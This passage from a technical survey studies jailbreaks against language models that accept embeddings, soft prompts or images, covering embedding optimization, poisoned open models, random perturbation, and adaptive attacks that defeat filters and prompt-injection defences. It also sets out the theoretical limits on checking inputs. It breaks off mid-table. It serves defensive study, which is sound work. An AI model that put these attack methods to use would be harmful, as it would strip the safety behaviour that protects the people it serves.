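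In practice, vectors have taken much less computation to find than tokens. In the 2023 experiments, Llama 2 7B gave the desired opening to every request, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard. They counted a request as a success if the attack worked at any point during optimization. By this measure, they succeeded on 100% of requests for all four models, except when they used a single vector on Vicuna, where they reached 99.4%. They needed nine iterations on average to get a compliant opening, which they estimate is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

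The universal vectors also compared well with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 iterations removed its refusals for 88.8% of the test requests. The universal vectors matched that after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, and they used less memory than fine-tuning.

These figures overstate how often the attack works, because Schwinn and colleagues checked for refusal phrases, and a reply without one could count as a success even if it contained nothing harmful. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on six models, judged the complete replies, and found an average success rate of 56.89%. On Llama 2, the rate fell from nearly 100% to 74%. The attack produces an agreeable opening more reliably than the harmful answer that should follow.

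In another experiment, Schwinn and colleagues found that text can do some of what vectors can. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of their questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best vector attack that relied on the model's ordinary output raised this to 25.5%. They reached 27.8% without vectors by asking each question in plain text, sampling 100 varied answers, and counting the question as correct if any answer was right.

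### Later attacks on open models

Yuan and colleagues' own attack has a different threat model. The attacker publishes a tampered copy of an open model, with added code that alters the embeddings of certain words while the model runs. A user downloads the copy and gives it ordinary text. The weights and prompts are unchanged, so scanning them finds nothing. A check on vectors arriving from clients would also miss the attack, because the tampering happens after the embedding table lookup.

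Across six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this attack succeeded on an average of 96.43% of 150 harmful requests without computing gradients. It took about 42 queries per request, ranging from 8 on Vicuna to 167 on Gemma 7B. The same classifiers guided the search and judged its success, which may have inflated the rate, because the search could settle on outputs that the classifiers wrongly counted as successes.

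Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues reported an even simpler attack in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026). They made small random changes to a prompt's embeddings and tried again with new random changes each time. This eventually produced an unsafe answer to all 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, on each of six models. They compared the attack with a recent token-based attack and with the soft-prompt attack of Schwinn and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one run produced an unsafe answer.

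| Model | No attack | Added tokens | Soft prompt | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 48 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 100 |

SmolLM3 and Mistral answered almost everything without an attack, so the first three rows are the most informative. The soft-prompt attack did worse on Mistral than no attack. The comparison somewhat favours the random method, because Dubey and colleagues gave it more than the standard 20 runs on difficult requests. They report, however, that extra runs did not help the other attacks. All six models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest open models.

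The random method was also faster, usually finding its first unsafe answer within a minute on one graphics processor, while the token attack took about 730 seconds per request. Dubey and colleagues used no gradients and no knowledge of the layers, so their results suggest that unsafe behaviour can lie very close to the embeddings of an ordinary prompt. A vector attacker could try this against an open model through a prompt-embeddings API, because the embedding table needed to construct the ordinary prompt is public.

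One disadvantage of vectors for an attacker is that they transfer poorly between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimized soft prompts of 80 embeddings against individual models and tested them on others whose embeddings had the same length. Across eight models, each soft prompt worked only on the model it was made for. Text attacks, by contrast, often transfer. An operator who keeps the model's weights and embedding table secret therefore has some protection that an operator of a public model does not.

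### What theory permits and forbids

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that one vector can control a model's output far more than one token can. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens, numbered 1 to 10, and always picks the most likely next token. A single starting token can then lead to at most ten different outputs. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which every possible output has a single starting vector that produces it. There are 10³ = 1,000 possible three-token outputs, and the vector for the output 4, 1, 8 is (0.3, 0, 0.7). In general, varying the starting token can produce at most V outputs, while varying the starting vector can produce Vᴺ, where V is the vocabulary size and N is the output length.

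A second theorem shows that one vector can determine the model's one-token reply to every possible one-token user input. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 10¹⁰ possible sets of replies, and a single starting token can select only ten of them.

Both proofs use a transformer built to read the vector as a lookup table, which is not how trained models work. Petrov and colleagues also tested a real model, LLaMA-7B. They gave it each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one vector instead, they found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens, and their search was not exhaustive.

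Earlier work had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite set of questions and answers. Yu and colleagues proved that token prompts of limited length cannot do this in general. For some sets of questions, every fixed transformer has some set of answers that no such prompt can make it give with the required accuracy.

The power of vectors also has a limit, which comes from how attention works. Suppose that one position in a text divides its attention among three words in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attacker puts a vector in front, and it draws half of the attention. The three words now receive 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so their ratios are the same as before. Petrov and colleagues write this as

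A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − A′ᵢ₀),

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that position *i* originally gave to word *j*, A′ᵢⱼ is the new value, and A′ᵢ₀ is the share taken by the vector. The vector also pulls the layer's output in one fixed direction. It cannot reorder which words matter most to that layer, whereas fine-tuning can.

Experiments on small transformers tested the limits of *prefix-tuning*, a stronger form of soft prompting that adds vectors at every layer. A model trained to sort numbers in ascending order reached 85% accuracy at sorting them in descending order after fine-tuning, but 0% with a prefix. Another model had learned four tasks and chose among them at random; a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix combined two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a counting task that required a new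 skill.

This limit is exact only for a layer whose other inputs stay the same. From the second layer on, those inputs have already changed, so attention among the words can shift too. Experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes can significantly change a large model's attention patterns, and that longer prefixes change them more. This challenges the view that prefixes leave attention unchanged, but it doesn't refute the single-layer proof, which concerns the ratios of attention among the original words. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar limit by treating a prompt as evidence about which of the tasks seen in training the model now faces. They concluded that some new tasks require a change to the weights.

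This limit does little for security, because a jailbreak does not need to teach the model anything. The attacker wants knowledge or skills that the model already has but normally withholds, and vectors are good at selecting and combining existing skills.

A sender who can set vectors at deeper layers has even more power over the model. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that performance dropped significantly when the researchers tuned only the first-layer embeddings instead of vectors at every layer. Tarasov and colleagues found the same ordering for recitation. With vectors at every layer, the 3B and 8B Llama models reproduced about 8,000 tokens exactly before the experiment ran out of memory. A server that accepts another machine's cache of keys and values therefore gives the sender more power than a server that accepts only prompt embeddings.

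### Pixels instead of vectors

An attacker who can submit text and images, and who has the weights of both the encoder and the language model, faces the same form of optimization problem as before, except that the unknowns are pixel values instead of vectors. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others used this approach in 2023 to break the safety training of models that accept images, when text attacks mostly failed on aligned language models. More efficient text attacks followed later that year.

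Images can be compared with the other inputs by counting bits. LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text model from 2023, turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers in the 7B version. Each pixel has three colours at 8 bits each, so the image contains 2,709,504 bits, or 4,704 per embedding.

| What the sender chooses | Most bits per position |
|---|---|
| A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 | 17 |
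| An image for LLaVA-1.5 | 4,704 |
| An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits | 65,536 |

At 16 bits per number, the encoder range contains at most 2^2,709,504 of the 2^37,748,736 possible sets of 576 embeddings. That is a tiny fraction, but it still leaves an attacker a lot of room. For comparison, the text that Llama 3.1 8B could read out of one unrestricted vector was about 4,900 bits. The two figures measure different things, since an encoder may discard much of an image's information. Still, they show that limiting a sender to the encoder range is a much weaker restriction than limiting it to tokens.

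An operator can compare these privileges with what a service needs. A client that uses embeddings only to keep its wording out of the server's logs, as in NVIDIA's example about the capital of France, needs one table row per position, or 17 bits. A client that chooses among 100 operator-approved soft prompts could send a number from 1 to 100, which takes seven bits. Accepting arbitrary vectors for either purpose gives the client thousands of times more choice than it needs. Clients that send embeddings from specialized models, another use NVIDIA lists, need vectors outside the table. To limit their privilege, the operator would have to define a smaller set of vectors that still contains all the legitimate ones.

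## What would a well-formed embedding be?

An operator who must accept vectors other than the rows of the embedding table has to decide which of them are legitimate. Sassaman and colleagues set two requirements for an input language. Designers must specify it well, and a program must be able to decide whether an input belongs to it with a feasible amount of computation. At least five definitions of a well-formed embedding are possible, but none of them meets both requirements and also keeps the model's behaviour safe.

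### Five candidate sets

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a sequence of *n* embeddings, each consisting of *d* 16-bit numbers. The candidates are:

- the *container set*, C = { x : 1 ≤ n ≤ N, and every number in x is finite };
- the *table set*, T = { x ∈ C : every xᵢ is a row of the embedding table };
- the *encoder range*, R = { x ∈ C : x = g(u) for some input u }, where g is the encoder and u is, for example, an image;
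- the *typical set*, P = { x ∈ C : p(x) ≥ τ }, where p is a probability density fitted to known legitimate embeddings and τ is a threshold;
- the *behaviour set*, S = { x ∈ C : Pr[M(x) ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε }, where M(x) is the model's reply, A is the set of acceptable replies and ε is a tolerated failure rate.

The container check decides C in one pass over the data, but places no useful limit on the model's behaviour.

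A server can decide T by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each table row, hashing each incoming vector, and comparing the vector with any row that has the same hash. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking a prompt of 640 embeddings takes 640 lookups and compares about 5 MB of data in total, which is far less work than running the model. The comparison is exact, so vectors from a client that rounds its numbers differently will fail.

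Each accepted vector identifies a token, so the server can recover the whole token string unless two tokens have identical rows in the embedding table. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard random initialization and training produce such a model with probability zero, though they note that someone could build one deliberately. An operator can rule out duplicate rows by checking the table once.

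If an input is in T, a client can do nothing with vectors that it couldn't do with tokens, but it can still send any jailbreak that someone could type. T also contains token strings that ordinary text should never produce, such as a user message with a system marker inside it, but the server can strip these markers as it would from text.

### Which vectors can an encoder produce?

Deciding R is a search problem because the server has only the embeddings and must determine whether the encoder could produce them from any image. If the client also sent the image, the server could easily run the encoder itself and ignore the client's embeddings.

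*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that a problem of this kind is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like the search for the best token prompt. The problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. The proof covers networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and asks for true or false values that satisfy every clause. Take the two clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or b or c", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network computes

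y = 1 − max(0, 1 − s),

where *s* is the number of alternatives that are true. The result is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. The network then adds up the results.

| a, b, c | Alternatives true in each clause | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The number 2 is in this network's range because some choice of values satisfies both clauses. With a thousand clauses, the question would be whether 1,000 is in the range. A fast test for range membership would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Katz and colleagues extend the construction to inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. They also argue that the problem is no harder than NP, but they do not prove that every solvable case has a solution short enough to write down. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*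 (2021) supplies that proof.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, proved that the exact question for R, whether some input produces a given output vector, is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four layers. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, showed that the time needed to answer it grows in the worst case roughly as 2ⁿ for a network with *n* inputs, assuming an unproved but widely used conjecture about satisfiability problems. They found similar exponential bounds for deciding whether a vector is close to the range, so allowing for rounding errors does not make the general problem easy.

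These are worst-case results for ReLU networks, and a particular trained encoder could be easier to invert. Lei and colleagues found an efficient inversion method for random-weight networks in which each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, but trained image encoders do not have this form. Exact methods are also far from the necessary scale. Katz and colleagues tested theirs on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, while the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has roughly 300 million weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a common design for image processing, but still cites the aircraft networks as evidence of its potential.

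A server could instead use gradient descent to search for an image that produces the submitted embeddings. If it found one, it could safely accept them. Otherwise, it could not tell whether no such image exists or the search had failed. Rejecting the embeddings in that case would make the check sound but incomplete, since it would sometimes reject valid embeddings from honest users.

Even a perfect test for R that required no computation would accept the embeddings of adversarial images, because the encoder produced them and they are therefore in its range by definition. The test guarantees only that a client sending embeddings can do no more than one sending images.

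### Hidden states from another model

When one model sends another its hidden states, the vectors its layers output, the receiver also needs a way to check whether they are well-formed. How hard this is depends on what inputs the sender was allowed to start from.

If the states must come from text, checking them is tractable. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different token strings almost always give different hidden states, and used this to recover the text from the states. In a standard language model, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Their algorithm, SIPIT, therefore tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the state there, then moves to the next position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, it makes at most about 1.3 million attempts, whereas there are about 10⁵¹ possible strings.

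SIPIT could serve as a recognizer. The receiver would accept the states if it found matching text, which it could then inspect. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens perfectly, testing on average 0.21% of the vocabulary. This took about 549 seconds, which is too slow for routine use. Rejection may take even longer, because a forged state matches no token and the receiver must try every token at that position, nearly 480 times as many as in the average successful search. An attacker could overload the server by sending forged states.

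Recognizing a correct match appears to be easy. Słowikowski and Majewski (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026) recovered text from GPT-2's hidden states and then ran the recovered tokens through the model again. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when any token was wrong than when all were right. All the target states came from real text, so the experiment does not show how the test would handle a state that someone deliberately placed very close to a real one.

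If the sender may choose the first-layer embeddings freely, the same kind of check excludes nothing. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that, in exact arithmetic, a GPT-style transformer can produce any sequence of final-layer vectors from some sequence of input embeddings. Each part of such a model adds a correction to its input, and normalization keeps the correction below some fixed size. If the input and output were single numbers, a very large input would therefore give an output above the target and a very negative one would give an output below it. Because the function is continuous, some input in between produces the target. The proof for vectors uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

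Jiang and Haghtalab also found embeddings for GPT-2 that decode at the last layer to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written long after the model was trained. Their theorem does not guarantee that such inputs are easy to find, and it does not apply to ordinary images, because there are only finitely many of them.

### Typical vectors and acceptable replies

The typical set addresses a problem that Evtimov and colleagues saw in deployed systems. When one model failed to stop invalid inputs, the models after it had to process data outside their "valid operational region". A density p can describe that region. The server can usually compute p(x) quickly, so P is easy to decide once the operator has chosen the density and the threshold.

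The check is weak because it depends on those choices. A density fitted to table rows describes text, one fitted to image embeddings describes images, and neither necessarily describes soft prompts. Whichever the operator chooses, the check guarantees only that a vector resembles earlier ones by that measure, and an attacker can search for harmful vectors that pass.

The behaviour set S is the one operators want. It allows a failure rate because a definition that required every possible reply to be acceptable would reject every input. Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, and the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so nearly every possible reply, including every harmful one, has a tiny chance of appearing.

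Deciding S exactly means adding up the probabilities of all acceptable replies. With a vocabulary of 128,256, there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible replies of 100 tokens. A server can estimate the total by generating a sample of replies, but the sample can miss rare failures. The server also has to test the complete prompt. A soft prompt that many users will place in front of their own questions must behave acceptably with every question, and a sample can cover only a few of them.

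Defining A, the set of acceptable replies, is the larger difficulty. Whether a reply is acceptable may depend on who asked, what they intend to do and what the law permits. An operator can train a classifier and define A as the replies it accepts, but S then guarantees only that the classifier will accept the reply.

### Finite sets and the halting problem

S is decidable, unlike the halting problem (determining whether a program will ever stop). A prompt has a maximum length, so C is finite, and a table with a yes or no for each member of C would decide S.

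Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine a version of the undecidability argument for text. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can correctly judge every prompt by what its program does. They acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose inputs and memory are limited, but they still use it as a guide to practical difficulty and note that malware detection has the same problem.

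In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input, which is the same type of question as whether any input produces a given vector. They show how the answer changes with the limits.

| Assumption about the encoder | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| Idealized, with inputs of any length | No |
| Inputs up to a given length | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
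| Fixed-width numbers, as in real computers | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Limiting length or precision therefore removes undecidability, but the computation is still infeasible in general. The table of yes and no answers for S is also infeasible, since a single embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits would need 2^65,536 entries, or about 10^19,728.

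So the obstacles to deciding S are the lack of a specification and the infeasible amount of computation required. Each is a failure to meet one of the two requirements that Sassaman and colleagues set. More computing power would help with the second, but an operator would still need to specify which replies to allow.

### Four test inputs

Four inputs show how the definitions differ. The first is a set of random Gaussian vectors, as in NVIDIA's example. The second is a benign soft prompt that a company trained for customer service. The third is a malicious soft prompt trained to make the model comply with harmful requests. The fourth is an adversarial image with the same purpose, embedded by the system's own encoder. For R, the encoder is the image encoder.

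| Input | Container C | Table T | Encoder range R | Typical P | Behaviour S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian vectors | Accept | Reject | Reject | Probably reject | Accept if the replies are harmless |
| Honest soft prompt | Accept | Reject | Almost certainly reject | Depends on the reference data | Accept |
| Hostile soft prompt | Accept | Reject | Almost certainly reject | Depends on the reference data | Reject |
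| Encoded adversarial image | Accept | Reject | Accept | Depends on the reference data | Reject |

The random vectors fail the test for R because there are only ten rows, and LLaVA-1.5 produces 576. A full set of 576 random rows would fail too. After rounding to bfloat16, each entry has at most a 1 in 512 chance of taking any given value, and the matrix has about 2.36 million entries, so the probability of any particular matrix is below 1 in 2^21,000,000. LLaVA-1.5 has at most 2^2,709,504 possible images, so the chance that the random rows match the embedding of any image is less than 1 in 2^18,000,000.

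P would probably reject them too. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimates the correlation dimension of a language model's embedding table, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. This estimate is much lower than for random vectors of the same length, so table rows have a structure that Gaussian noise lacks.

S might accept the noise, since a nonsensical reply may do no harm. An operator who still wants to reject the noise as a sign of a broken client would need another check.

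The comparison between the two soft prompts matters most. C accepts both, T rejects both, and R almost certainly rejects both too. P might separate them, but only if honest and hostile training leave different statistical traces. Only S separates them by definition, because they differ in what they make the model do.

### Must a server choose between a computable check and a safe one?

These results suggest a dilemma for any server that accepts new vectors from strangers:

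1. A check guarantees acceptable behaviour only if every input it accepts belongs to S.
2. A check is useful only if it accepts the inputs that the service exists to handle, such as customers' soft prompts or images.
3. C and P are practical to compute, and so is T where the service needs only text, but all three accept some inputs outside S.
4. Nobody can compute S, because A has no complete definition and exact computation would cost too much even if it had one.
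5. The server can therefore have a check that it can compute or a check that guarantees safety, but not both.

R is in a worse position than either option, since it is infeasible to decide and would still admit adversarial images.

The third premise is certain for C, which accepts nearly everything, and for T, which contains every text jailbreak. For P, it is a prediction about attackers that experiments have to test, because a density could in principle exclude every harmful vector. The fourth premise concerns exact answers for arbitrary inputs. An approximate test that catches most attacks can still be worth running, although it guarantees nothing about attacks designed to pass it.

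A server does not have to decide all of S if it can find a smaller set that lies inside S and is easy to check. For example, it could accept only 100 soft prompts that the operator has tested. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar restriction for text, a list of approved inputs or outputs, and note that it makes the model less useful. Testing can't prove that the 100 soft prompts are safe with every question, but the operator at least knows what the clients will send. The dilemma applies in full to services that let clients supply vectors nobody has seen before.

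### Does text have the same problem?

The strongest objection is that text has the same problem. It has no recognizer for harmful meaning either, since a tokenizer accepts every string and T contains every jailbreak. Companies run text services anyway, so the dilemma may not be a reason to refuse embeddings.

Theoretical work on filters supports the first part of this objection. Besides their argument from Rice's theorem, Glukhov and colleagues proved a result for replies of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, that an encoded harmful reply is as harmful as the original, and that the filter has no information about which encodings the user can reverse.

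Suppose a user and a model share a code that swaps one harmful reply with one harmless reply. A filter that sees the harmless reply can't determine whether it is literal or stands for the harmful one. The same swap is possible for any pair of replies, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. This follows from a demanding standard, which forbids any reply that the user could possibly decode into something harmful. The theorem also concerns only outputs, and a filter that can see the user's instructions may find the code in them. Glukhov and colleagues did not prove a corresponding impossibility for inputs of limited length.

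Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no input filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

In a common puzzle, the solver squares a number *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. With n = 33, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and compute 2⁴ = 16. When *n* is the product of two very large primes, there is no known shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the primes, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the previous result.

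The attack in the proof works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using a puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt. A text generator normally makes random choices between words, and here the puzzle and the encrypted request take the place of the random numbers. Because they look random, the prompt looks like any other.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A faster filter does not have time to solve the puzzle.

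The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also requires a model that decodes such prompts, and Ball and colleagues describe the models in their construction as contrived. In two further theorems, they extend the result to any filter that runs in polynomial time, whether or not it is faster than the model, by letting the model cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. They also prove related limits for output filters and for filters that edit prompts. These results rule out a general method for producing a fast and reliable filter for every model, but they don't show that today's models respond to such hidden requests.

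The objection is therefore right that no check on text guarantees safety, so an operator who moves from text to vectors does not lose such a guarantee. The operator does lose a form of the input that people and filters can read. With text, a moderator can read the log to see what the user asked for. Another company's filter can process the same words, even if it has a different tokenizer and embedding table. After an incident, the operator can search old requests for the same phrases. With vectors, a search for near copies could miss other uses of the same attack, because very different vectors can produce the same output, as Tarasov and colleagues found.

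A filter could take vectors as input instead, but it would need to handle sequences that match no text, and its own network would be open to attack. Schwinn and colleagues successfully attacked Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content.

Text can be unreadable too. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a user who shifts every letter by three places and tells the model how to shift them back. But most honest users write plainly, so an operator can refuse text that looks like a cipher and turn away few of them. The same rule for vectors would reject honest soft prompts along with hostile ones, since neither can be read as text.

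## How is a check tested against an attacker who knows it?

A server that can't compute the behaviour set has to rely on an approximate check, and only experiments can show how many attacks the check stops. The share of known attacks that the check rejects is a poor guide to security, because the people who made those attacks weren't trying to pass this check.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the detectors they studied. The detectors were meant to catch adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no real change but an image classifier gives a wrong answer. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack took no account of it. When they aimed the same attack at the defended model, it succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion.

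An *adaptive attack* is one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. Carlini and Wagner consider two such attackers. One knows how the defenders built and trained the check, and the other also has its parameters.

### The check as a constraint

An attacker without a check to pass looks for added vectors *v* that minimize L(F(e, v), y), the loss for a compliant reply *y* to the request *e*. Suppose that a check computes a score c(e, v) and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold *t*. The attacker's problem is now

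minimize L(F(e, v), y) over all v, subject to c(e, v) ≤ t.

Ordinary gradient descent can't enforce a complicated constraint like this one. Attackers therefore usually turn it into a penalty and solve

minimize L(F(e, v), y) + λ c(e, v) over all v,

where the weight λ sets how much passing the check matters compared with getting the reply. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this form often makes a check look stronger than it is. A small example shows the problem. Let *v* be a single number, the loss (v − 4)², the check's score v² and the threshold 9, and suppose that the model complies whenever the loss is 4 or less. Every value of *v* from 2 to 3 is then a successful attack. The penalty form has its minimum at v = 4/(1 + λ).

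| λ | v | Loss | Check's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | The check rejects the input |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 | The attack succeeds |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | The check accepts, but the model refuses |

Only weights between 1/3 and 1 work. An evaluator who tried only 0 and 3 would wrongly report that the check had withstood an adaptive attack. With a real network, there may be no single weight that works for the whole search. At each step, Bryniarski and colleagues work on whichever condition the input does not yet meet. In a second version, they remove the part of the step that would undo progress on the other condition. They used these methods to defeat four detectors that nobody had broken before.

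The penalty works less well on text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds improbable. They added a perplexity penalty to the objective of a token-based attack. At the largest weight they tried before the attack became ineffective, only 20% of the prompts passed the stricter version of the filter. But by 2024, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* had described an attack that succeeded against a similar filter in front of Llama 2 7B by discarding any candidate prompt that the filter would reject.

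Jain and colleagues attribute the filter's early success to the difficulty of searching over tokens. If the inputs were continuous, they would expect an optimizer to "quickly melt through the combined objective". Embeddings are continuous, so a filter's good results on text are weak evidence that a similar filter would work on embeddings.

### Checks that block or randomize gradients

Some defences change the input before it reaches the model. If a function *r* rewrites the input *x*, the attacker has to minimize the loss L(r(x)), which is hard when *r* has no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that such a defence may stop the standard attack while leaving the model just as vulnerable.

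Their first remedy is a differentiable stand-in. The evaluator runs the real defence forwards, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient on the way back. If *r* changes its input only slightly, the approximation can be to treat *r* as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ L(r(x)) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at r(x).

Suppose *r* rounds a number to the nearest whole number and the loss is (r(x) − 3)². At x = 0.4 the rounded value is 0, and a tiny change in *x* leaves it at 0, so the true gradient is zero and the search stops. The stand-in gives a slope of 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. If the evaluator increases *x* by a tenth of the slope's size, or 0.6, *x* becomes 1.0. Further steps give 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. The last value rounds to 3, which brings the loss to zero.

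The second remedy is for defences that make random choices. A gradient calculated for one choice may be useless for the next, so the evaluator averages over *n* fresh draws r₁, …, rₙ:

∇ₓ E[L(r(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(rᵢ(x)).

Averaging over a defence's random choices lets an attacker find inputs that work for most of them. One defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many such choices as "computationally impossible". The averaging attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack.

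Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed that they worked against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obstructing gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made for that purpose, and their designers' claims held up. Those claims were modest, though, since even the better model misclassified more than half of the images under attack.

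Certain signs suggest that an attack failed because of bad gradients. One is random search beating a gradient attack, which should do better because it uses more information. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can obstruct gradients without showing any of the usual signs. The signs are still useful as warnings. Dubey and colleagues' random changes to embeddings beat soft-prompt optimization on five of six models, even with no check in place. This suggests that the soft-prompt attack was weaker than it could have been, so stopping only that attack would be weak evidence that a check works.

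### The record since 2018

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen an objective so poor that even a perfect optimizer would not have found a working attack.

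Research on language models then repeated much of this history. In March 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reported breaking all eight of the defences it tested against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes new wordings, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Attacks on the filter PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time. The language-model search raised the attack success rate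 against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%, with a median of 37 queries per success. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in every one.

All of these attackers wrote text, but evaluations with vectors have had the same problem. Circuit Breakers is a training method against jailbreaks, and its designers tested it with an attack on embeddings. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to that attack and reached a success rate of 100% on both released models.

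Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" is no longer a safe assumption. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 copies of a language model search together for prompt injections and share their findings. They tested models without external filters in 100 scenarios where the attacker tried to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

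| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
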